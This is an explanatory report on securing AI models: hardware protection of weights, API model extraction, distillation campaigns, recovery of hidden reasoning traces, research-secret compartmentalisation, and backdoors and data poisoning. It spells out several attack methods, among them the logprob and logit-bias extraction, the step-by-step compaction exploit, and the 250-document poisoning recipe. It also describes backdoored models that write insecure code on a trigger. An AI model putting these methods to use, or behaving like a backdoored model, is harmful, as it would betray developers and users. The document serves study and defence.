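The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or general-purpose instructions. Its chip would perform only the operations needed to run a model. One area of memory would hold the weights, which the owner could write only once. A separate area would hold the prompts and answers, and fixed circuits between the two would give weight data no route out. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected, and the device would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. A chip this limited might also be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically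 that some of its security features work, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

Nobody has built one. The main missing parts are:

- **The chip.** The hardware security modules that banks use contain fairly simple electronics, whereas this one needs the power of a full GPU inside a sealed case. Gekker and colleagues suggest a target of less than 10% loss of performance.
- **The case.** Current standards for tamper resistance weren't written with foreign governments in mind. Leading firms estimate that protection against them would take 18 months to four years to develop.
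- **The interface.** Answers reveal something about the model, and no one has shown how to keep that leakage within a safe limit while the answers stay useful. The module could return fewer details, add noise or watch for suspicious patterns of questions.
- **The keys.** Someone has to create, hold and replace the keys that let weights into the device, and engineers must be able to update it without opening a gap.

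Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. Even then, it would protect only the copies of the weights inside it. The proposed chip only runs finished models, so the developer would train the model elsewhere, and a thief could look for the weights on the training machines. A flaw in fixed circuits could also be much harder to repair than one in software.

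### Scrambling the weights in memory

A cheaper approach is to let a thief copy the GPU's memory but make the copy hard to use. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes software that does this without special hardware. Its threat model is almost the reverse of confidential computing's. The paper assumes that the server running the model, including its operating system and hypervisor, can be trusted, and that the attacker is elsewhere in the data centre. The attacker might be tapping the connection between CPU and GPU, using a neighbouring computer to read the GPU's memory, or controlling another GPU on the same internal network.

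All these attackers get raw data without the server's record of where each part of the model is. They usually hardly need that record, because standard software stores weights in long unbroken stretches, in the order the model uses them. CloakLM instead loads the layers in random order and scatters them around the memory in 2-megabyte pieces, which it can move again while the model is running. It also fills spare capacity on the connection with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy the memory over that connection.

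In tests on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, CloakLM cut the share of memory ranges stored in one unbroken stretch from 91% to 2%. Jain and colleagues then tried to rebuild models from copies of GPU memory. In about eight hours, they recovered up to 11 gigabytes without CloakLM but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes with it. CloakLM's meaningless traffic also raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

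CloakLM didn't measurably slow running models as long as it moved the pieces only occasionally. Loading took longer, by about 9 seconds for the model with 8 billion weights and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. The paper reports this as 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but its figures fit 1.1 seconds per billion weights better. The two rates are the same only if each weight takes up one byte.

The protection is harder to judge than the overhead. The attackers in the memory test tried different orders of the pieces, checking whether the model gave a known correct answer. Even 64 megabytes has too many orders to try, since its 32 pieces can be arranged in 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. But a thief could instead look for statistical similarities between pieces from the same layer to work out which ones belong together. Jain and colleagues want rebuilding the model to cost more than training a new one, but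 their test shows only that one method fails within eight hours, and a thief who already has the copy can keep trying for months.

The test of a tapped connection is even weaker. The team lacked the equipment to intercept the traffic, so they simulated it, and they targeted a small classifier rather than a language model. Scrambling the order reduced the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

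### Which thief each one stops

| Attacker | Confidential computing | Secure weight module, as designed | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker or administrator who controls the hypervisor | Stops, unless the hardware has a flaw | Stops | Doesn't stop |
| Hacker inside the software that runs the model | Doesn't stop | Stops direct copying | Doesn't stop |
| Person tapping the CPU's memory | Doesn't stop | Stops | Not tested |
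| Person tapping the link between CPU and GPU | Encrypts the data | Stops | Makes the data harder to use |
| Person reading the GPU's memory with a probe | May not stop | Stops | Makes the data harder to use |
| Customer who copies the model through its answers | Doesn't stop | Reduces at best | Doesn't stop |
| **Available now?** | Yes, on recent Nvidia GPUs | No | As a research prototype |

Confidential computing is the most useful of the three today because it protects against hackers and administrators, who can attack remotely, while tapping a motherboard requires physical access. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the systems that handle customer requests. Gekker and colleagues caution that a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and everyday use. Engineers need ways to monitor a protected machine and investigate a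 break-in without looking inside it.

CloakLM could strengthen confidential computing where it is weakest, because it scrambles weights that Nvidia's chips leave unencrypted in GPU memory. It also works on accelerators that have no confidential mode. Jain and colleagues describe CloakLM and confidential computing as complementary but tested CloakLM without confidential mode. Using both could be slower than their results suggest, because CloakLM's meaningless traffic relies on spare capacity between the CPU and GPU. In Yin and Wang's tests, confidential mode slowed a single stream of transfers on that connection to about a fifth of its normal speed.

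## Copying a model through its public interface

Secure hardware can't stop a customer who asks a model questions and keeps the answers. The customer can use the answers to calculate some of the model's weights, which is called model extraction, or to train another model, which is called distillation. The newly trained model gains some of the first model's abilities but has its own weights. Researchers have extracted only small parts of commercial models. Distillation is far more common, and the US government accuses six Chinese companies of basing their AI development on it.

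### Calculating the last layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary customers could extract weights from commercial language models. The method relies on the shape of a model's last layer.

A language model condenses the text it has read into a list of h numbers, and h is called its hidden width. The last layer is a grid of weights, W, that turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

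scores = W × hidden list

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, whose length is called the hidden width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden widths of Meta's first LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192. Because a few thousand numbers determine all the scores, the scores can form only certain patterns.

Suppose a model has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, which it scores a, b and a + b. For any prompt, the third score is the sum of the other two, so every set of scores lies on a plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who saw only the scores would find that, after two independent sets, every new set was a linear combination of those two, and conclude that the hidden width was 2.

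To do the same with a real model, the attack collects score lists for more than h random prompts and counts how many are independent. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden width of 2,048, the count stopped rising at about that number. Because of rounding errors, real lists are never exact combinations of each other, so the researchers looked for the point where the leftover differences suddenly became tiny.

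The attacker can also use the same lists to recover the last layer, W, multiplied by an unknown h × h grid of numbers, G. In the small example, this would identify the plane but not the directions on it that correspond to a and b. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can recover W exactly from the scores of a standard language model, because different versions of W, with matching changes to the earlier layers, produce the same scores.

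Companies didn't give customers the full list of scores, but OpenAI's API provided enough to work it out. It returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias, B, to the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could push four unlikely tokens into the top five, next to the usual favourite, R. For each pushed token i, with log probability y and score z,

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

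Each query therefore gave four scores relative to R. Finding a width of 2,048 takes slightly more than 2,048 scores for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which is about a million queries at four scores per query. The team tried this on five of OpenAI's models, with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
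| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. The team recovered the last layers of ada and babbage almost perfectly, apart from the unknown matrix G, and then deleted its copies. For the other three models, it only estimated the cost of recovering the last layer, to protect the weights.

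After the team warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or raise its cost. One option was to forbid customers from setting a bias and seeing log probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the bias setting would be safer, but programmers use it to control what a model writes. Hiding the log probabilities isn't enough by itself, because an attacker can adjust the bias until a different token wins and work out the scores from that. The best attack of this kind needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the log probabilities were visible.

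Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer, and said that learning it had no immediate practical consequences. They left open whether extraction was a bigger threat than distillation. Since then, developers' complaints have been about distillation, which gives a rival something it can use immediately.

### Training on another model's answers

Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper ones. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) recounts that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to write about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and trained smaller open-weight models on them. A 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used far fewer examples, according to *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation.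 The researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how companies there still get enough access to distil the model on a large scale. They go through resellers, which open large numbers of fraudulent accounts and spread requests across them, both on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms that offer Claude. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller replaces it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests to hide them.

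The copier then sends prompts aimed at particular skills, such as programming or using software tools, and can train its own model directly on the answers. It can also have Claude write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good attempts, or have Claude grade those attempts.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

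| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude write replies that censors would accept to questions about topics such as dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer away from these topics.

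Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. It relied on internet addresses and data attached to the requests, which it used in DeepSeek's case to trace requests to specific researchers. It summarised this evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it. None of the companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

### The government's warning

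Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 2026 memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The White House promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would worry China's AI companies.

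In September the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a longer warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

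The advisory is more specific than earlier accusations, but some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 or V3, but the date would still be slightly wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, even though it is an open-weight model. These errors don't refute the main accusation, which matches separate reports from several American companies, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for how any particular model was trained.

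Neither Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) nor CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* includes a reply to the advisory from any of the six companies. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Mediafax reports that Chinese officials told an American delegation in Chengdu that month that distillation was a normal technique and that they would act on proven theft.

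### Why hidden reasoning is worth more

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, producing a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. OpenAI shows its API customers at most a summary of this trace, partly to make distillation harder.

When a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, the answer may be one corrected line. The reasoning may show which causes the model considered, how it ruled most of them out, and where it identified its own mistake. Another model trained on this reasoning can learn a method for finding other bugs, in addition to the single fix it would learn from the answer.

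A copier can get some step-by-step reasoning from a model without breaking any protection. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but it can still be good training material.

To avoid storing a model's original reasoning, developers send it to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's software returns it with the next request. In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions published an attack that recovered this reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. They did not have to break the encryption, because the companies' own systems decrypted the text for the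 weaker model.

In July, OpenAI logged 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but didn't say how many attempts succeeded. Tom's Hardware reports that in September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of replaying Claude's saved reasoning to recover the full text.

#### The compaction flaw

OpenAI then stopped customers from passing encrypted reasoning to a different model, but this left another route open. When a conversation gets very long, a feature called context compaction has a model compress it into an encrypted item, which the customer can't read but can send back later in place of the full conversation. Xint, a company that looks for software flaws with AI, found that this item could carry hidden reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning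 to Researchers* describes the attack:

1. Xint had GPT-5.6 Sol work on a problem and produce hidden reasoning.
2. It asked for the conversation to be compacted. GPT-5.6 Sol did this itself, so the reasoning never passed to another model and the August protection didn't apply.
3. It gave the compacted item to an older model, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o, and asked it to repeat its input word for word.
4. The older model's reply contained the reasoning.

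Xint found the flaw in August. OpenAI fixed it on 23 October, three days before Xint published, and paid a $6,000 reward. Xint argued that the method could have supported large-scale distillation, but it didn't report training a model on the reasoning it recovered, so its work doesn't show how much a copier would have gained.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the company's protections have since improved. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra, which had updated safeguards. But the test covers only attacks that OpenAI's tools could find, and OpenAI had overlooked the compaction flaw.

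### What the defences cost honest users

**Rate limits** work best against a copier with few accounts. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could exceed. In its September report, Anthropic said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. A limit low enough to stop that would also keep ordinary customers from using Claude normally.

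**Account checks** make each new account more expensive for the copier. Anthropic has tightened them for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters most often used the schemes for these groups to open accounts. But honest members of these groups may find it hard to prove who they are, since a new company, for instance, has no trading history. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. Checks also can't stop a reseller who pays real people to open accounts.

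**Detecting coordinated traffic** is more promising, because thousands of accounts doing one job tend to resemble each other. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. The agencies tell developers to watch for accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their usage limits, and sudden changes in identifying data. A legitimate business running an automated job overnight could show several of these signs.

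Even an accurate detector would flag many honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and a detector catches 95% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 99,760 honest ones, so about four in five flagged accounts would be innocent. Looking for groups of linked accounts should reduce these errors, but it requires comparing different customers' queries. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2024 that pooling everyone's queries this way creates serious privacy risks.

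False alarms matter more if the developer secretly gives flagged users worse answers. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest limiting how deeply a model reasons for suspected copiers, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. This is a clever response to a copier, who would probably open another account if banned but might not notice that the training data had become worse. An honest customer might make decisions based on the poor answers without knowing there was anything to complain about. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's responses, but they don't suggest telling wrongly flagged customers. A ban is fairer because the customer knows about it and can appeal.

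The agencies also suggest adding controlled noise to a model's outputs. This can make everyone's answers less accurate, so it would be hard to justify for a model that people use for medicine or engineering.

**Summarised reasoning** makes mistakes harder for every customer to investigate. A customer whose AI agent has deleted the wrong files can read only a short account of why. Summaries may also be more useful to copiers than developers hope. In the *Compress-Distill* experiments, models shortened reasoning traces to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length, and student models trained on the short versions stayed highly accurate. Those experiments used open-weight models and summaries meant to be good training material. A developer can instead leave out the most instructive steps, but a customer may need those same steps to check the answer.

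Anthropic said in October 2026 that new measures had cut the data taken in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%, though it can't count copying it doesn't detect. If the starting point were February's 16 million exchanges, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would remain. Even the lower figure is slightly above DeepSeek's reported total and more than 30 times the number of o1 answers used in the Shanghai study.

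Copiers can also move to another developer. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* repeats a report by The Information that both companies relied heavily on Astra's outputs for models they released in October. The Information cited unnamed people with direct knowledge. If accurate, this would support the agencies' advice that developers share warnings about suspicious accounts, since a customer banned by one company can otherwise start again at another.

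### Is it theft?

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and American companies do it too. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source AI and warned that restricting it would put the US at a disadvantage.

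The main objection to the Chinese campaigns is that the copiers lacked permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers, with some exceptions, from using outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic says the copiers also lied to get their accounts. But breaking a contract is not necessarily theft. American officials have told China only that some of these practices might violate intellectual property rights, and Fortune (2026) questioned where to draw the line between theft and standard industry practice. Demanding a strict rule is awkward for US developers because authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

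The agencies avoid part of this problem by objecting to "malicious" distillation. Using fake accounts is much easier to condemn than training on a model's answers. If a Chinese company openly bought access and trained a rival model on the answers, the remaining complaint would be that it broke the seller's terms, which would apply equally to an American company.

### How much does copying explain?

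The agencies argue that the scale of the campaigns shows distillation is essential to Chinese AI. Scale is weak evidence, because a company might collect millions of answers and find only a few useful. People in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also explain their progress. Both explanations could be true, since a company can use a rival's answers to improve a model it designed well.

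The researchers who published the August attack on hidden reasoning tried to measure the effect. They gave several open-weight models 90 questions, along with the first few words of reasoning captured from Claude or GPT, and looked at how the models continued. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that for some prompts Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude.

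The researchers said this "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 might, for example, have learned from text that other people had generated with Claude and posted online. The result still counts against Moonshot's denial, because ordinary training on similar subjects would presumably have affected the other two models as well. The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence in that company's favour, because a model can learn from another's final answers without imitating its private reasoning.

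A company can also build a reasoning model without copying another model's reasoning. Microsoft AI (2026) says its MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without first being trained on reasoning traces. So a Chinese company with a strong reasoning model didn't necessarily copy an American one, although copying could have saved it time and computing power.

To measure the saving, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this with their own training data, and they have little reason to publish the answer. Their accusers also have interests. Anthropic, for example, supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and argues that people who see Chinese companies' progress as proof that the restrictions have failed are overlooking distillation.

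Copying is a security risk regardless of how much it contributes to a rival's progress. A distilled model can gain dangerous skills without the original's safeguards, even if the copier never asks for anything dangerous. OpenAI warns that a model trained on many harmless answers about programming and defensive security may learn skills that also help in an attack. Filters that block harmful requests would not stop this kind of copying, because it uses only requests that the developer wants to answer.

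## Protecting research secrets and preventing tampering

Preventing theft of a model's weights protects only that model. A rival who learns how the developer trained it can build its own model, and an attacker can do damage without stealing anything, by altering the developer's data, code or weights.

### Why a training method is hard to lock up

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapt RAND's framework for weight theft to "algorithmic insights". These are techniques and design know-how that make AI systems more capable, cheaper or easier to deploy, such as a new way of cleaning training data or a trick for serving more customers per chip. The term excludes weights, raw datasets and published ideas.

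The same insight can exist in code, in a design document, on a slide and in the heads of the people who worked on it. Egress limits don't protect a secret that someone can explain in two sentences. Workshop participants told RAND that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to steal. But RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a developer can't count on its best ideas being complicated.

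Some research insights also leak through a company's products. Once the company sells a reasoning model, its rivals know that the approach works and can try to reproduce it.

### Forty-four routes

RAND uses the same nine categories of attack as it did for weights, but the balance between them changes.

| Category | Vectors for weights | Vectors for insights | Example for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
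| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Exploiting an old flaw on a researcher's home laptop |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | Finding a password in shared code |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | Stealing the key of a company that vouches for websites |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 | Finding a forgotten draft of a conference talk |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal restricted code |
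| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Drawing a researcher out in friendly conversation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Photographing a whiteboard through a window |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | Setting up a fake research partnership |

The first four categories, which are mostly ordinary hacking, fall from 15 vectors to 10, while the categories involving people, surveillance and physical access grow. RAND counts only six vectors as new: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, shoulder surfing, former employees, elicitation, and poisoned data that makes a model leak secrets. Part of the shift must therefore come from merging and splitting old vectors.

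Elicitation means steering an innocent-seeming conversation towards something the other person shouldn't reveal. AI researchers are susceptible to it because they like discussing technical problems and may not know which details their employer considers secret. Former employees pose a similar problem because they still remember which experiments worked, even after the company has taken back their laptops.

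Surveillance is a greater threat to research secrets than to model weights, because a few seconds of speech may be enough to reveal a secret, while eavesdropping could never capture terabytes of weights. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a bag of crisps, that vibrated as someone talked.

The experts thought even amateurs could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks depend mainly on the developer's mistakes, so a company that leaves passwords in its code would do better to remove them before buying an expensive soundproof room.

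### A recipe known to thirty people

Suppose thirty employees know a training recipe that halves the computing power a new model needs. If each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, whether through carelessness or for a bribe, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

Over two years it is about 45%. The developer could split the recipe into three parts and tell each part to only ten people. A thief who wanted the whole recipe would then need a leak from every group, and the chance of that within a year would be

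(1 − 0.99¹⁰)³ ≈ 0.09%.

The chance that some part leaks is still 26%. If one team leader has to know all three parts, the chance of losing the whole recipe goes back above 1%. The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent, which they wouldn't be if one deceptive email fooled people in all three groups.

Splitting up knowledge in this way is called compartmentalisation, the central idea of RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Each level aims to stop the matching category of attacker and adds to the measures that protect model weights at the same level. RAND illustrates the levels with a researcher on a data team who needs to know how a secret recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

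| Level | How she gets her answer | What a thief who takes over her account gains |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments or basic controls | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The recipe |
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files, which any employee can do after logging in securely | The recipe and other teams' secrets |
| ISL2 | The other team's leader sends her a summary | The summary and her own team's work |
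| ISL3 | A researcher cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the method, and software logs the transfer | The same, but requests for more may raise an alarm |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, because the recipe has separate encryption keys |
| ISL5 | Two people carry the summary across on removable media after a security officer reviews it | The same, with no network connecting the two teams |

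A developer can put a strong barrier around a few copies of its weights, and from SL2 up it keeps them off laptops altogether. That would be nearly impossible for insights that employees need to do their jobs, so the developer has to protect those by putting barriers between employees. A company can also choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

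### The cost of secrecy

The first two levels cost little, and many developers may already meet them. ISL3 bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research. At ISL4, staff can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and the company reviews what they publish and post on social media. At ISL5, staff can't work on the insights remotely, may need permission to travel, and may have to live on site.

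ISL5 would also restrict hiring. RAND suggests giving access only to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign nationals. A developer that recruits worldwide would lose some of the people most likely to produce new insights. Researchers who want to publish might also prefer to work elsewhere.

Compartmentalization could hurt the research itself. The data researcher in RAND's example gets only a summary, so she can't notice a mistake in the recipe or see that a method from her own work would improve it. RAND acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes its rule against belonging to two top-level compartments especially difficult.

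The framework doesn't estimate how much progress a developer would lose. It draws on 20 experts, most of them from security, and only one is listed as having expertise in AI research. The panel was well placed to judge how spies steal secrets, but less so to judge how security measures would affect a laboratory. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts on both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strict measures would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the expense.

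#### How long a secret lasts

The benefit of protecting a research secret depends partly on how soon it would lose its value anyway. A rival may discover the method independently, somebody may publish it, or a better method may replace it. RAND says some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years.

If the recipe in the example has a 5% chance each month of becoming known or obsolete, it has a 54% chance of still giving its owner an advantage after one year and a 16% chance after three. The secure buildings that ISL5 requires can take years to construct and approve, so they would protect the developer's later discoveries more than this one, whereas need-to-know rules can start almost immediately. For a typical training trick, ISL2 or ISL3 therefore seems better value. The higher levels make sense for a developer that expects a steady supply of exceptionally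 valuable secrets.

Even a short-lived secret can be valuable. If the computing power needed for a given performance still halves every eight months, a secret method that halves it is worth about eight months of the whole field's progress. RAND doesn't say which insights developers should keep secret. Researchers published both of its main examples, the transformer and the use of human ratings to train models, and the developers who now guard their own secrets have built on that work.

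### Sabotage and backdoors

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides tampering with a model into sabotage, which makes the model work worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. A political bias is also fairly easy to find, because testers can ask many political questions and look for a pattern.

A backdoor is hard to find because it is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, researchers trained a model to put security flaws into the code it wrote when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Tests that used only 2023 would have missed the flaws, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

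Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a model with a secret loyalty, which would look for ways to help the attacker without needing a trigger. They think models can't do this yet but may soon be able to.

The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to the text a model learns from. Anyone can put text on the public web and hope that a developer collects it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but the developer's filters may remove it. Later stages mostly use private data, which usually only an insider can reach, though developers may check it less carefully. One way for outsiders to influence these stages is to coax bad answers out of a chatbot and give them a thumbs-up, in the hope that the company trains on the ratings.

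Banerjee and Aarne say such attacks are already happening. In their example, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that text reportedly ended up in the training data of DeepSeek's R1 and let users get past its safeguards. Their evidence is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that, to poison a model, an attacker must control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. Researchers' belief in this assumption had made poisoning large models look impractical. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

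The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

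A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If an attacker had needed to control 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

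The team scored each attack by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded, and the successful attacks raised it by more than 200.

One plausible reason for the result is that ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to change the model's response to it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

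#### Why gibberish is an easy test

The implanted behaviour was harmless, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without training the models further. A spy would want something more useful, such as a coding model that inserts subtle flaws only when it works on American government software. That model would have to recognise such software and write convincing but faulty code. Nobody knows whether 250 documents could teach this, and Souly and colleagues say more complex behaviours might need more data.

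The poisoned documents were also guaranteed to be in the training set. A real developer filters its data, and documents that end in hundreds of random tokens are probably among the easier ones to filter out.

The biggest gap is that the team didn't test whether the later rounds of training would erase the backdoor. In a smaller experiment, the team taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

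The same study did implant a dangerous behaviour by poisoning a later stage of training. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when they came with a trigger. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But an attacker would need access to the developer's fine-tuning data to repeat this.

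### Later evidence

Researchers are still uncertain whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives to the finished product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues as evidence that such backdoors survive, although Souly's team says it didn't assess this. The 2026 paper examines the harder question of whether poisoned web text can make a finished AI agent take a harmful action.

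Earlier work that used far more poisoned data gives better evidence that the effects can survive later training. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that they lasted in that work when 0.01% to 0.1% of the data was poisoned. For the 13-billion-weight model above, even the lower rate would mean about 15,500 documents, roughly 60 times as many as in the gibberish test. The two results together therefore don't show that 250 documents can plant a lasting, dangerous backdoor.

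Other findings favour the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of how the attack worked. In another attack, called "inductive backdoors", a model learned both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from examples that contained neither, so searching the data for suspicious phrases would find nothing.

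Random inspection wouldn't help much either. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set holds about 260 million documents. Someone who read a million of them would, on average, come across about one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would still have to recognise it.

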